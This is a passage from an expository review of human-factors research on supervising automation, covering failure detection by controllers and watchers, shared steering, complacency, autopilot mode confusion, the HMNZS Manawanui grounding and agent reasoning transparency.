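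In 1980, Wickens and Kessel published an experiment that compared two kinds of extra work and found a clearer pattern. According to Micalizzi, the second tracking task disrupted failure detection in manual mode but not in monitoring mode, while mental arithmetic did the reverse. This suggests that controllers detect failures partly through the processes that produce their own movements, and that watchers detect them by looking and thinking. The result doesn't fully agree with the earlier study, in which the tracking task also impaired the watchers' detection.

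Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, found evidence for the part of this explanation that concerns watchers. They asked people to watch an autopilot for failures while also deciding whether patterns of dots matched one they had memorised. Covering the patterns with a grid of lines slowed people's answers, especially when they were also watching the autopilot. Making the answers harder to key in caused no such extra slowing. Watching therefore seems to use the capacity for seeing and thinking more than the capacity for responding. They argue that automation may shift an operator's workload from responding to perceiving more than it reduces it.

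An experiment that Kessel and Wickens reported in 1978 directly tested the natural conclusion that controllers feel a failure through the stick, and the result went against part of it. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes the experiment. People did the tracking task with a joystick that had either 520 grams of resistance or none. Kessel and Wickens expected people to detect failures less well without the resistance, but detection did not get worse.

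A failure to find a difference is weaker evidence than a difference would have been. Still, the result counts heavily against the idea that controllers in this task needed to feel force. Other versions of the view survive it:

- Controllers may feel where their hand is and how fast it is moving. Muscles and joints supply this information even when the stick offers no resistance.
- Controllers may know what movement they have commanded without having to feel it. This knowledge is the basis of what psychologists call a forward model, the brain's prediction of what one's own action will bring about.
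- Controllers may learn from trying inputs and seeing what happens, which a stick without resistance also allows.
- Controllers may build up a lasting knowledge of how the system behaves. The transfer experiment supports this version directly, because the benefit remained after people had let go of the stick.

Showing watchers the autopilot's stick movements on a second display would help separate these possibilities. The watchers would then know the input but neither feel nor choose it. If they became as quick as the controllers, knowing the input would be enough, and a designer could supply the missing information without giving anyone manual control. If they stayed slower, feeling or choosing the input would also have to matter.

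The joystick result has little bearing on the icing accidents, because a laboratory joystick's resistance comes from the stick itself and stays the same when the simulated system fails. In icing, the force that builds up on an aircraft's control wheel comes from the aircraft and grows as the problem gets worse. Wickens and Kessel had made an exception for failures that push back on the control in this way. The joystick result is therefore compatible with the NTSB's judgement that pilots flying by hand at Monroe would have felt something wrong.

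All the surviving versions apply best to failures that change how a system responds to its controls. Ice causes such a change, because the same movement of the wheel no longer has the same effect. But when the aircraft near Cali was given a wrong destination, it still turned exactly as its computer commanded, so comparing the command with the turn would have revealed no discrepancy. Wickens and Kessel suggest that this limit also helps explain why watchers did better than controllers in a flight-simulator study, where the failures made the aircraft drift slowly off course without changing how it handled.

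### Sharing the controls

If people need to know and feel the input, a designer can let the human and the machine steer together through one physical control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out the case for and against this in cars. It takes its basic distinction from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who called control shared when human and computer work on the same task at the same time, and traded when they work on it at different times. A driver who lets the car steer on the motorway and takes over at the exit is trading control.

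In shared control, two parties together do a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. People often use the term more broadly than this. A lane-departure warning doesn't count, because the driver still does all the steering. The computer that stabilises a fighter aircraft doesn't count either, because no pilot could do that job alone.

Abbink and others recommend haptic shared control, in which the machine applies a turning force to the steering wheel. The driver can feel the direction of the force and either follow or resist it. The angle of the steering wheel still determines the angle of the road wheels, as in an ordinary car. Drivers can already buy simple versions as lane-keeping assistance that requires them to hold the wheel, and researchers have built accelerator pedals that work similarly.

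On the information view, it matters whether the person and the computer move the same physical control. Some shared systems instead mix the two inputs electronically, after the person's input has left the control. Suppose the person in the cursor example pushes the stick by one unit while a computer secretly adds half a unit. Even with no failure, the cursor will move at 3 cm per second instead of the expected 2. The person's residual then reflects the computer's help as well as any failure, and the person can't tell which is responsible. When a driver and a computer turn the same wheel, the driver's hands are on the combined input, so the driver's prediction can still be right.

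A shared wheel can also reveal some of the automation's mistakes early. If the car's camera system misclassifies a line of tar as a lane marking, the driver will feel the wheel begin to pull the wrong way. But if the system fails to detect a pedestrian, the wheel may stay straight, and the driver will feel nothing unusual and can catch the mistake only by looking at the road.

de Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether shared control is worth having. Their article grew out of debates that they staged for students over ten years. One of them argues that haptic shared control could remedy the familiar drawbacks of automation, including loss of awareness and loss of skill. Another replies that traded control is the most promising way to make roads safer. De Winter had already co-written a critique in 2011 which found that shared control improved driving only meagrely compared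 with driving by hand. Abbink and colleagues answered that better driving was not its purpose. They want it to keep drivers in the loop, so that they can catch the automation's errors when it reaches the limits of what it can do.

That defence is reasonable, but it means that studies of steering accuracy can't settle the argument. The relevant comparison is how drivers who share control and drivers who trade it perform when the automation makes a mistake. De Winter and colleagues found few experiments that compared sharing and trading directly, and cite only two. By contrast, one review they mention covers 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a car that has been driving itself.

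The three eventually agreed that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. On an empty motorway the driver seldom needs to intervene, so constant joint steering brings little benefit. On a busier road the automation is more likely to need correcting, and a driver whose hands are already on the wheel can feel how it is steering.

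## The view that awareness follows attention

One explanation of why people lose track of automated systems is that awareness depends entirely on attention. For example, a driver whose hands are on a shared steering wheel can feel it pull towards a line of tar, but this only helps if the driver is paying attention. In the strict form of this view, control affects awareness only by changing what people pay attention to, so a watcher would know as much as a controller if both paid the same attention to the same signs.

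The view's main strength is that it can explain both results in which watchers keep track of a system better than controllers and results in which they do worse. Controlling a system makes people look at it but also takes effort. Watchers should keep track of the system better than a controller if they spend the effort they save on following it, and worse if they spend it on something else.

The view also predicts that awareness can change even when control doesn't. Someone watching a machine should become less aware of what it is doing when given a second task, and more aware when given a reason to distrust it. Explanations based on making decisions or knowing the inputs don't predict these changes, because the watcher neither decides nor steers in either case.

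### Pilots who did better by watching

In *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* (1977), Ephrath and Curry had fifteen professional pilots land a simulator by instruments in zero visibility. The pilots flew some approaches entirely by hand and left others to the autopilot. On the rest, they controlled either the lateral axis (left and right) or the longitudinal axis (up and down), and the autopilot controlled the other. A failure could occur on either axis or not at all, and the wind ranged from calm to gusts of 30 knots.

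The pilots detected a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was flying the axis that failed. According to Gawron, the only failures they missed were on an axis they were flying by hand. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the rule of 2000.

Ephrath and Curry also measured workload by timing how quickly the pilots reacted to an unrelated signal. Workload was lowest when the pilots only monitored and highest when they flew. (Gawron's review reports the reverse, which contradicts the paper's abstract.) Gusty wind increased workload and slowed detection, as one would expect if pilots busy with the controls have less attention to spare.

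But workload doesn't explain the whole result. Detection times did not rise steadily with workload, and Ephrath and Curry concluded that whether a pilot flew or monitored an axis had a large effect of its own. The result is also hard to reconcile with a simple view that awareness follows attention. A pilot who flies one axis by hand presumably attends most to that axis and neglects the one the autopilot is flying, yet the pilots were worse at detecting failures on the axis they were flying.

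The attention view can explain this only by distinguishing attention to the steering from attention to signs of failure. A pilot concentrating on keeping a needle centred, for example, may never ask why it keeps moving. Sheridan made a similar distinction in 1976, in a guideline that Gawron quotes. He recommended leaving control to the machine if steering "requires full attention to steering displays" and leaves little time for other displays that would reveal a failure.

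Other possible explanations have more to do with the evidence the pilots had than with their attention. Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, note that the simulator did not move and that the failures were deviations from the flight path. Pilots flying by hand therefore couldn't feel the aircraft turn or pitch, and lost one of the usual benefits of being in control. The autopilot may also have held the path more steadily than they did, making a drift easier to notice.

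### When control helps and when it gets in the way

In the Illinois tracking experiments, controllers detected failures faster than watchers. In 1981 William Rouse proposed a way to reconcile those results with the landing study. In a passage that Gawron quotes, he suggested that controlling a system helps people detect failures only if it gives them cues that directly reveal a failure and their workload is low enough for them to use those cues. Otherwise, controlling just adds work that takes attention away from detecting failures.

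Both conditions fit the two sets of experiments fairly well. The Illinois students had only one cursor to control and got a useful cue from controlling it, while the pilots had a whole approach to fly and got little help of that kind.

A small formula shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose that a person gives a share *a* of their attention to the signs of a failure, and that these signs have a strength *c* per second. If the chance of noticing the failure at any moment is proportional to *a* times *c*, the probability that the person has noticed it after *t* seconds is

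P = 1 − exp(−*act*)

The following numbers are invented:

| Person | Attention *a* | Cue strength *c* | Noticed within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 0.3 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Watcher | 0.6 | 0.08 | 62% |
| Controller with attention halved | 0.15 | 0.2 | 45% |

The controller attends half as much as the watcher but does better, because the controller's cue is two and a half times as strong. If a gusty wind or a radio call halves the controller's attention, the watcher does better. They do equally well when the controller's share of attention is 0.24. In the strict attention view, *c* would be the same for both people, and whoever attended more would always do better. Rouse lets *c* depend on whether the person is in control, so his proposal combines the attention view with the information view.

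Cue strength also matters when everyone is watching. Gawron describes a 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, in which pilots monitored an autopilot during simulated final approaches. They missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift by a quarter of a degree per second. They missed fewer failures when a caution light came on.

Rouse called his idea a conjecture, and it is hard to refute. A researcher who already knows the result can always explain it by saying the controllers had a strong cue or were too busy to use one. To test the idea properly, an experimenter has to decide in advance which cues each person will get, or record what people attend to.

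### Ice and a failing engine

Van Den Eijkel and colleagues came closer to such a test. They had 20 licensed airline pilots fly a Piper Seneca, a light twin-propeller aircraft, in a simulator that moved. Each pilot faced two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once while using the autopilot. In one, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice made the elevator, which controls pitch, less effective, so the nose slowly rose.

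Only the engine failure showed up on a gauge. The manifold pressure, which indicates how much power an engine is producing, began to drop at once. No display clearly indicated the ice, and the aircraft had no trim indicator. But the controls were back-driven, meaning that the autopilot moved the control column as it steered, so a monitoring pilot could see or feel the column creep forward to hold the nose down.

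The experimenters told the pilots that they were evaluating the simulator's realism, and mixed in four other flights to make the problems less predictable. The pilots talked aloud as if to a co-pilot, and a problem counted as detected when they mentioned that something was wrong.

The pilots took about as long to detect the engine failure when flying by hand (20.75 seconds on average) as on autopilot (20.4 seconds), but they tended to notice different signs first. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 first noticed the drop in manifold pressure, five a drop in airspeed and two the movement of the aircraft. By hand, 13 first noticed the aircraft rolling and yawing, or their own need to correct it, and only seven the manifold pressure. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think the autopilot left pilots with more attention for the engine gauges. If so, the extra attention made up for the weaker signs they got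 from the aircraft's motion. The autopilot did not control the throttle, so the pilots still had to manage the speed, which may have helped some of them notice that it was falling.

The pilots detected the ice after an average of 69.8 seconds when flying by hand and 77.7 seconds when flying on autopilot. If the type of control made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.058), slightly above the usual limit of 5%. The averages may understate the advantage of flying by hand, because the aircraft began to stall after about 90 seconds, which alerted any pilot who had not yet noticed the ice. This happened on eight of the autopilot flights and two of the manual flights.

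During the icing flight, 13 pilots kept a hand on the column while the autopilot flew, and 11 of them noticed a problem before the stall. Only one of the other seven pilots did. Those with a hand on the column detected the problem 23 seconds earlier on average (p = 0.008). This difference is much larger than the one between flying by hand and using the autopilot.

This is hard to reconcile with the strict attention view, because nobody in either group was flying, yet what they could feel seems to have mattered a great deal. But attention may have played a part too. The pilots without a hand on the column could have seen it move if they had looked, so touch may have helped because it alerts people who are looking at something else. The pilots also chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been more careful. An experiment that assigned hand positions at random would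 settle this.

Two pilots who were flying by hand also failed to notice the ice until the stall. This is odd because they must have been holding the nose down, or the aircraft would have pitched up earlier. Van den Eijkel and colleagues infer that these pilots pushed the column forward or adjusted the trim without realising that they were correcting a problem. The experiment didn't test this directly, but it is plausible, and it would mean that people can respond to a strong cue without becoming aware of it. Other pilots deliberately stopped trimming and let go of the column to see what the aircraft would do.

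Noticing a problem was also much easier than understanding it. Only six pilots named icing as a plausible cause, and others suspected a jammed elevator, a trim fault or shifted cargo. These results show that pilots can tell from a moving control column that something is wrong without knowing what it is. The figures aren't reliable estimates of how airline crews would do in service, because the simulated cockpit was unfamiliar to the pilots and lacked alerts that an airliner would have.

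A control column can even mislead pilots, as it did before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737, crashed near Jakarta in January 2021, killing everyone on board. According to van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, the left thrust lever moved back during a right turn while the right one stayed at climb power. The autopilot could not hold the turn against the uneven thrust, and the aircraft began to roll slowly to the left. The crew had been monitoring the flight path poorly and did not notice the roll until an alert warned them of the bank. By then the autopilot had turned the controls fully to the right, so the crew thought the aircraft was banking too far to the right. The pilot steered left and rolled the aircraft onto its back.

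### What people do with freed attention

The autopilot seems to have helped the pilots only because they used the freed attention to check the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which freed attention had both a benefit and a drawback. Twenty-four young adults had three tasks on one screen: keeping a target centred with a joystick, managing the fuel in an aircraft's tanks, and watching four gauges for out-of-range readings. A computer took over one of the tasks for ten minutes at a time, except in a comparison group.

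When the computer took over the joystick or fuel task, people responded faster to the gauges. They also seemed to detect more of the faulty readings, though this gain was statistically borderline, and the gain from automating the joystick task faded with practice. But they supervised the automated task imperfectly. The experimenters had built in occasional irregularities, such as a slow drift of the target, and asked people to report them afterwards. People reported 50% of them when the computer did the joystick task, 40% when it watched the gauges and 25% when it managed the fuel. Some may have noticed an irregularity but forgotten it by the end of the block, so these figures could underestimate what they saw.

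Gawron reports a later comparison in which people did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand, and either looked after the engine gauges themselves or supervised a computer that did so. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they looked after the gauges themselves, but less than 40% when they supervised the computer. Among pilots, the figure was less than 60%.

These experiments are about the best evidence available for the attention view. Monitoring the gauges by hand only requires spotting a bad reading and pressing a key. It involves no feedback through a control stick and no complicated choices, so under either the information view or the decision view, being in control should give little advantage. The difference is whether people think they need to look. One objection is that people who do the whole job see more faults than people who only have to catch the computer's misses, and rare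 events are easier to overlook.

Looking away from a machine doesn't prove complacency, because someone who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may just be using their time well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, therefore varied how reliable and how consistent the automation was.

The 1992 report describes the first of their two experiments in detail. Twenty-four adults did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while a computer monitored the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the fault and press a key within ten seconds. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but warned them that the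 computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

One group worked with a computer whose reliability never changed. For half of this group it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for the other half it caught nine. A second group worked with a computer that alternated between catching 14 faults and catching nine from one block to the next.

The groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, people with the inconsistent computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80%. People with the consistent computer continued to do badly, and their results did not differ significantly whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven. Sensible use of time can't explain their behaviour, because a person whose computer misses seven faults in ten minutes has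 good reason to check it often.

Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep it as long as the device behaves the same way. On this account, a computer that performs equally well in every ten-minute period, even if not very well, gives people no reason to revise their opinion of it. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the computer off, so it caught nothing. People who had worked with the consistent computer improved but did not catch up with the other group.

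However, some of the evidence doesn't fit a simple picture of attention well. The people who caught more faults did no worse at tracking or fuel management, though one would expect them to if they caught those faults by moving attention to the gauges. They may have had attention to spare or timed their glances better, or the measures may have been too coarse to detect a small decline. The experiment measured detections and reaction times, so it can't show how often people looked at the gauges.

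Reliability may still have an effect. Gawron mentions another experiment from the same research group in which people detected fewer automation failures as the automation became more reliable. Both reliability levels in the complacency experiment were far below what an airline would accept. An autopilot that fails once in a pilot's career might make people much less watchful than a computer that fails twice in ten minutes.

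The second experiment provides stronger support for the attention view. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the computer's misses very well, and its consistency no longer mattered. They neglected the automation only when they had other things to do, but most employers automate a task so that people can do other things. The Illinois students, however, were slower when watching even without another task. Someone watching a moving cursor carefully may still miss a fault, even though a glance can be enough to spot one on a gauge.

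The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats attention as central to complacency. It concludes that experts as well as beginners can become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome the problem.

### Ten minutes back in control

If people neglect automation because they have stopped expecting trouble from it, giving them the task back for a while might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tried this with the same combination of tasks over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine gauges from the computer for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took over. The computer handled the gauges throughout for the remaining participants.

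All the groups detected few of the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes. Both groups that then controlled the gauges manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures afterward, even though the computer was controlling the gauges again.

On the attention view, people improved because ten minutes of dealing with every fault reminded them how often the gauges needed attention, and they kept looking afterwards. The rule of 2000 can't explain the improvement, because the same people were watching the same kind of automation before and after those ten minutes.

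Learning could also explain the improvement. Kessel and Wickens had found that people who first controlled a system were later better at watching one, and ten minutes of catching faults by hand may have taught people what a fault looks like. Renewed attention seems more likely, because they had already been monitoring for 40 minutes and beginners usually learn to recognize a faulty gauge quickly. But none of the groups got a reminder or a change of routine without manual control. If a reminder worked just as well, a designer could improve monitoring without ever returning the task to the operator.

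The method is attractive to an airline or a plant operator because it keeps the automation in place most of the time. But people have to be able to do the job by hand when it comes back to them, on top of whatever else they are doing. In the 1992 experiment, people showed no lasting loss of performance when a task returned to them after ten-minute spells of automation, though the report cautions that longer spells might have drawbacks.

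### Drivers with something else to do

In Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over immediately. This frees some of the driver's attention, and the manufacturer can't easily control where it goes. A driver who watches the road has the same view as one who steers, and more attention to spare for it, while a driver who watches a video doesn't see the road. Researchers who tell drivers to watch the road may therefore get opposite results from researchers who give them a video, even with the same car, and averaging the two results would reveal little about automation.

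Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski, in *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, recorded where drivers looked when they had something else to do. Seven people each took two 15-minute drives in a simulator while doing simple tasks on a tablet, such as watching short videos. They could switch the automation on and off whenever they wanted. On one drive, they looked away from the road 52% of the time with the automation on and 40% with it off. On the other drive, the figures were 60% and 27%.

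The drivers' attention did shift when control shifted, but automation wasn't the only reason. They presumably took over when they thought the road needed it, and they would have had more reason to look at those moments regardless of who was steering. The figures also don't show what the same people would have done without a tablet. Telling drivers to watch the road may not work for long, because watching for rare hazards is tiring and people tend to detect fewer of them as a drive goes on.

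Pradhan and colleagues compared two ways of keeping drivers engaged. On one drive, the system only tracked the driver's gaze and issued an alert after seven seconds of inattention. On the other, a display projected in the driver's line of sight also described upcoming situations and how the car would handle them, and the system added a voice if the driver was not paying attention. An experimenter triggered the alerts by hand on both drives.

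With the descriptions, drivers looked away from the road more while the car was driving itself, but they rated their awareness of upcoming situations higher, at 6.5 on average compared with 4.8 without them. They also spent more of the last seconds before a takeover looking at the road, 77% compared with 58%. The ratings are weak evidence because they come from seven people who judged their own awareness after both drives and had just used a system that announced what was coming. But if the ratings are roughly right, the descriptions helped these drivers know more about what lay ahead while looking at the road less.

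## The view that automation changes things without showing it

The drivers who heard what their car was about to do seemed to know more about what lay ahead, even though they looked at the road less. Perhaps people lose track of a machine mainly because it shows them too little. Woods and Sarter make this argument about airliners in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), as they had in their 1995 paper, one of the four sources for the rule of 2000. They say pilots lose track of an autopilot because it can change its behaviour without a new instruction and give them little sign of the change.

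Woods and Sarter drew on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with crews and instructors. Pilots said they often wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Woods, Sarter and Charles Billings call the result an automation surprise, in which the crew expects the aircraft to do one thing and it does another.

Crews usually discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour and not from the displays. For example, they notice that the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

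- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- People have gaps in their understanding of how it works.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Having another agent in control doesn't by itself create any of these conditions. If Woods and Sarter are right, a machine that made its actions and plans obvious could keep its supervisor nearly as well informed as someone working by hand. But they don't expect a display to solve the whole problem, and they also want fewer modes, more training, and ways for pilots to direct the automation without switching it off.

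### A mode change that nobody commanded

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does with a given input. Airliner autopilots have many modes and switch between some of them by themselves. The following example uses a simplified autopilot with two vertical modes, "climb" and "capture". The capture mode levels the aircraft off at a target altitude.

| Altitude | What happens | Mode afterwards |
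|---|---|---|
| 3,000 feet | The pilot sets a target of 5,000 feet and a climb of 2,000 feet per minute | Climb, with a target |
| 4,600 feet | The autopilot begins to level off | Capture |
| 4,700 feet | The pilot turns a wheel to ask for a gentler climb of 1,000 feet per minute | Climb, with no target |
| 5,000 feet | The aircraft keeps climbing | Climb, with no target |

If the autopilot had still been in its original mode at 4,700 feet, turning the wheel would have changed only the rate of climb, and the aircraft would have levelled off as planned. In capture mode, the same movement cancels the levelling off. The pilot didn't know the autopilot had switched to capture mode, so didn't foresee that turning the wheel would change the mode again.

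The pilot now has 18 seconds before the aircraft passes 5,000 feet. The altimeter and the climb rate look as the pilot expects until the aircraft fails to level off. The only earlier evidence is a changed abbreviation on the flight mode annunciator, the part of the main display that names the current modes. A pilot could therefore watch the basic instruments diligently and still be surprised.

The example does not fit the rule of 2000 well. The autopilot made the first change, but the pilot made the second unintentionally, and the pilot is unaware of both.

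People can also lose track of a mode when it doesn't change as they expect. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983. The pilots probably did not recognise that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode, which holds a compass direction, instead of switching to navigation mode, which follows the planned route. A display that announced only completed mode changes would not have alerted them. Barshi, a NASA researcher, therefore wants displays to show current modes, changes about to happen, and expected changes that can't happen because their conditions aren't met.

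### Looking at the indicator

Researchers have tracked pilots' eyes to test whether they use the annunciator. In one experiment, twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario with difficult automation events in a full-mission simulator. They looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They frequently failed to notice automatic mode changes or to check that the modes they had selected themselves had taken effect. In another experiment, crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways but relied little on the annunciator.

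These results support Woods and Sarter's complaint that the annunciator is a poor display. But they also fit the attention view, since pilots can't learn anything from an indicator they don't look at. Change blindness, the tendency to miss a change that happens while one is looking elsewhere, connects the two explanations. Movement on a screen can attract attention, but someone who looks back after it has ended sees only the new state. To notice the change, they have to remember the old state or know that the new one is wrong. An abbreviation on an annunciator gives them little help, because it looks normal even when it is the wrong one for the situation.

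The Commercial Aviation Safety Team analysed 18 events in which airline crews lost awareness of their aircraft's state. In all 18, the crew's attention had shifted away from managing the flight path beforehand. Some crews had deliberately turned to other work, such as paperwork, while others had become disoriented. Because the team selected events in which crews had lost awareness, the analysis can't show how often crews look away without losing track of the aircraft's state.

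In the 747 experiment, pilots also sometimes looked at the mode indications without processing them deeply enough to understand what they meant for the aircraft, partly because they had gaps in their knowledge of the more complex modes. Better attention alone would not solve this problem. In Endsley's terms, these pilots perceived the mode but failed at comprehension or projection.

Even a long look at the right indicator is weak evidence of awareness. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* notes that pilots may look at the same place because they are checking the effect of a control movement, responding to an alert or trying to explain something odd. It adds that pilots generally look at an instrument with a strong expectation of what they will see. This expectation makes monitoring efficient, but it can also lead a pilot to glance at a wrong mode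 without noticing it. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, describe monitoring as making sense of the situation rather than scanning the instruments.

### A partner that made no mistakes

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) examined whether more autonomy could make a team work less well. They gave people a software partner that never made a mistake, to try to rule out bad decisions by the machine and too much trust by the crew, either of which can otherwise be blamed when automation surprises a crew.

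Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played a computer game in which they and the partner collected coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. Neither player could see the other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in. The partner reported when it had finished a task but gave no other information. Each student played once at each of four levels of autonomy:

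1. The student ordered each basic step, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
2. The student gave commands that combined several steps.
3. The student told the partner to find or deliver a particular colour, and the partner chose where to search.
4. The student gave one command to achieve the goal, and the partner made every decision from then on.

As autonomy rose, the students found the partner less demanding but ranked themselves as less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were statistically clear. Coordination also broke down most often at the highest level of autonomy. Both players spent time holding blocks of the same colour almost only at this level, which meant that one of them was wasting effort. The partner also blocked the student's way into a room far more often than at any other level. Teams lost only ten blocks in the experiment, by dropping them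 in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order, but five of those losses were at the highest level.

Johnson and colleagues attribute these problems to opacity, meaning that team members can't keep track of one another's state and actions well enough to work together. For example, a student and the software partner might each fetch a red block when the team needed only one more, though both chose sensibly given what they knew. Bad decisions by the software can't explain the problems, because it did each task efficiently and remembered everything it had seen.

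The design separates opacity from error but not from loss of control. At the highest level, students no longer chose which colour the partner was after and no longer knew what it was. At the lower levels, they knew because they had given the order. The result could therefore also support the view that making decisions keeps people aware. A fifth condition, in which the partner made all the decisions but displayed its current target, would separate the two explanations. If duplicated work disappeared in that condition, students would have needed only to know the target, not to choose it.

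The effect on overall performance is much less certain. Average completion times began to rise as autonomy reached its highest level, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). They point out that 83% of students recorded their fastest time at a lower level, but about 75% would do so even if autonomy made no difference, since each of the four levels would be fastest about a quarter of the time. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the time lost to poor coordination, such as 30 seconds of duplicated work, was too small to detect when completion times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run. Most students (63%) thought their team had performed best at the third level, and only 17% chose the fourth.

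### The loss of HMNZS Manawanui

A machine can also do exactly what its mode requires while the people in charge believe it is in a different mode. On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui was surveying uncharted water close to a reef off Upolu, in Samoa. Two azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel, drove and steered the ship. They followed the bridge controls when the crew steered "in hand" and held a set heading in autopilot.

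The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the sequence from the ship's voyage recorder:

- At 18:11 the ship turned onto a heading of 340 degrees, towards land.
- At about 18:13 the crew put it in autopilot, judging by how the thrusters moved.
- At 18:14:47 the officer in charge of the ship tried to turn right, away from the reef. The thrusters did not follow.
- At 18:15:57 he told his supervisor that he had no steering to the right.
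- At 18:16:43 he ordered the thrusters to push backwards. They kept pushing forwards, and the ship sped up.
- At about 18:17:59 the ship struck the reef at around 10.7 knots, having approached at about 6.
- At 18:27:40 the crew disengaged the autopilot and regained full control of the thrusters.

Attempts to move off the reef failed. Everyone on board abandoned the ship safely, and it later caught fire, capsized and sank.

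Seventy seconds after he first tried to turn the ship, the officer reported that it wasn't turning. But the crew didn't disengage the autopilot until nearly 13 minutes after that first attempt. In the meantime, they treated the problem as a machinery breakdown, shut down the engines and tried the backup controls. They could see that something was wrong but did not understand what, which is the same gap between perception and comprehension that Endsley found in her navigation experiment and the crash near Cali.

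The officer gave the thrusters his full attention from the first failed turn, and nobody on the bridge was passively accepting a machine's choices. The accident is therefore a better example of opacity than of lost attention or involvement. But the crew had engaged the autopilot themselves, so it isn't an example of an uncommanded mode change. They seem to have forgotten the autopilot was engaged, or never to have registered it. The rule from 2000 doesn't predict that people will be unaware of a setting they chose.

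The inquiry attributed the grounding to human error and found no evidence of a steering or control failure. It identified many contributing factors, including training, supervision and poor procedures. The supervisor, for instance, had not completed all the thruster courses and lacked the navy's endorsement for this ship. The first step in the drill for a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot. If the crew had followed the drill, they could have regained control without working out what was wrong.

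Woods and Sarter object to explanations that stop at human error. They argue that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. The voyage recorder shows a clear difference between the thruster angles the officer ordered and the actual angles. A display designed on Woods and Sarter's principles would have made the autopilot's override of the controls hard to miss. It might have saved the ship, though people who already know what went wrong easily overestimate how clear a warning would have been. An electronic chart alarm had been sounding since 18:15:20, and nobody comments on it in the recording.

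### What a better display would have to do

Adding information isn't enough to make a system observable. Woods and Sarter call data available if they appear somewhere, but they call a system observable if people can easily work out from its displays what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. They propose testing whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for. An annunciator fails this test if a pilot has to stare at it to catch a change.

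They want new displays to emphasise changes and upcoming events, and to let pilots spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. Their model is the moving map, which shows an aircraft's position and planned route together, so a pilot can see that the route bends the wrong way without reading and combining several numbers. A similar picture of the vertical path would help in the climb example above, but they think it is much harder to design because it has to represent time as well as three dimensions of space.

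The Comair icing incident near West Palm Beach shows how hard it can be to choose the right amount of feedback. A sound whenever the trim moves would be a nuisance, because trim moves all the time. A single alarm at a fixed limit may come too late or too early. Woods and Sarter prefer feedback that grows stronger as the autopilot works harder. The moving control column in the Piper Seneca experiment gave pilots something like this.

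Feedback also takes effort to use. Woods and Sarter observe that people need more information and communication as events become faster and more difficult, so a clumsy interface adds the most work when they are busiest. The aid that flagged changed values on the simulated ship, for instance, was useful after an interruption but a burden the rest of the time. Designers may therefore do better to summarize changes when an operator returns to the screen than to highlight every change all the time.

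### Showing the machine's reasons

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested the remedy on a program that recommends decisions. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulation for the US Army Research Laboratory. When something threatened the convoy's route, a program called RoboLeader proposed an alternative, sometimes a wrong one, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The researchers varied how much of RoboLeader's reasoning participants could see, and measured complacency by how often participants accepted a wrong proposal.

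Wright and colleagues ran the experiment twice with different amounts of background information. In the first run, participants received information only about the route they were on. Seeing the program's reasoning made them less complacent, presumably because a poor reason gave them grounds to question a recommendation they couldn't easily check. But when the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous, participants became more complacent again. They also performed worse, and their trust matched the program's reliability less well.

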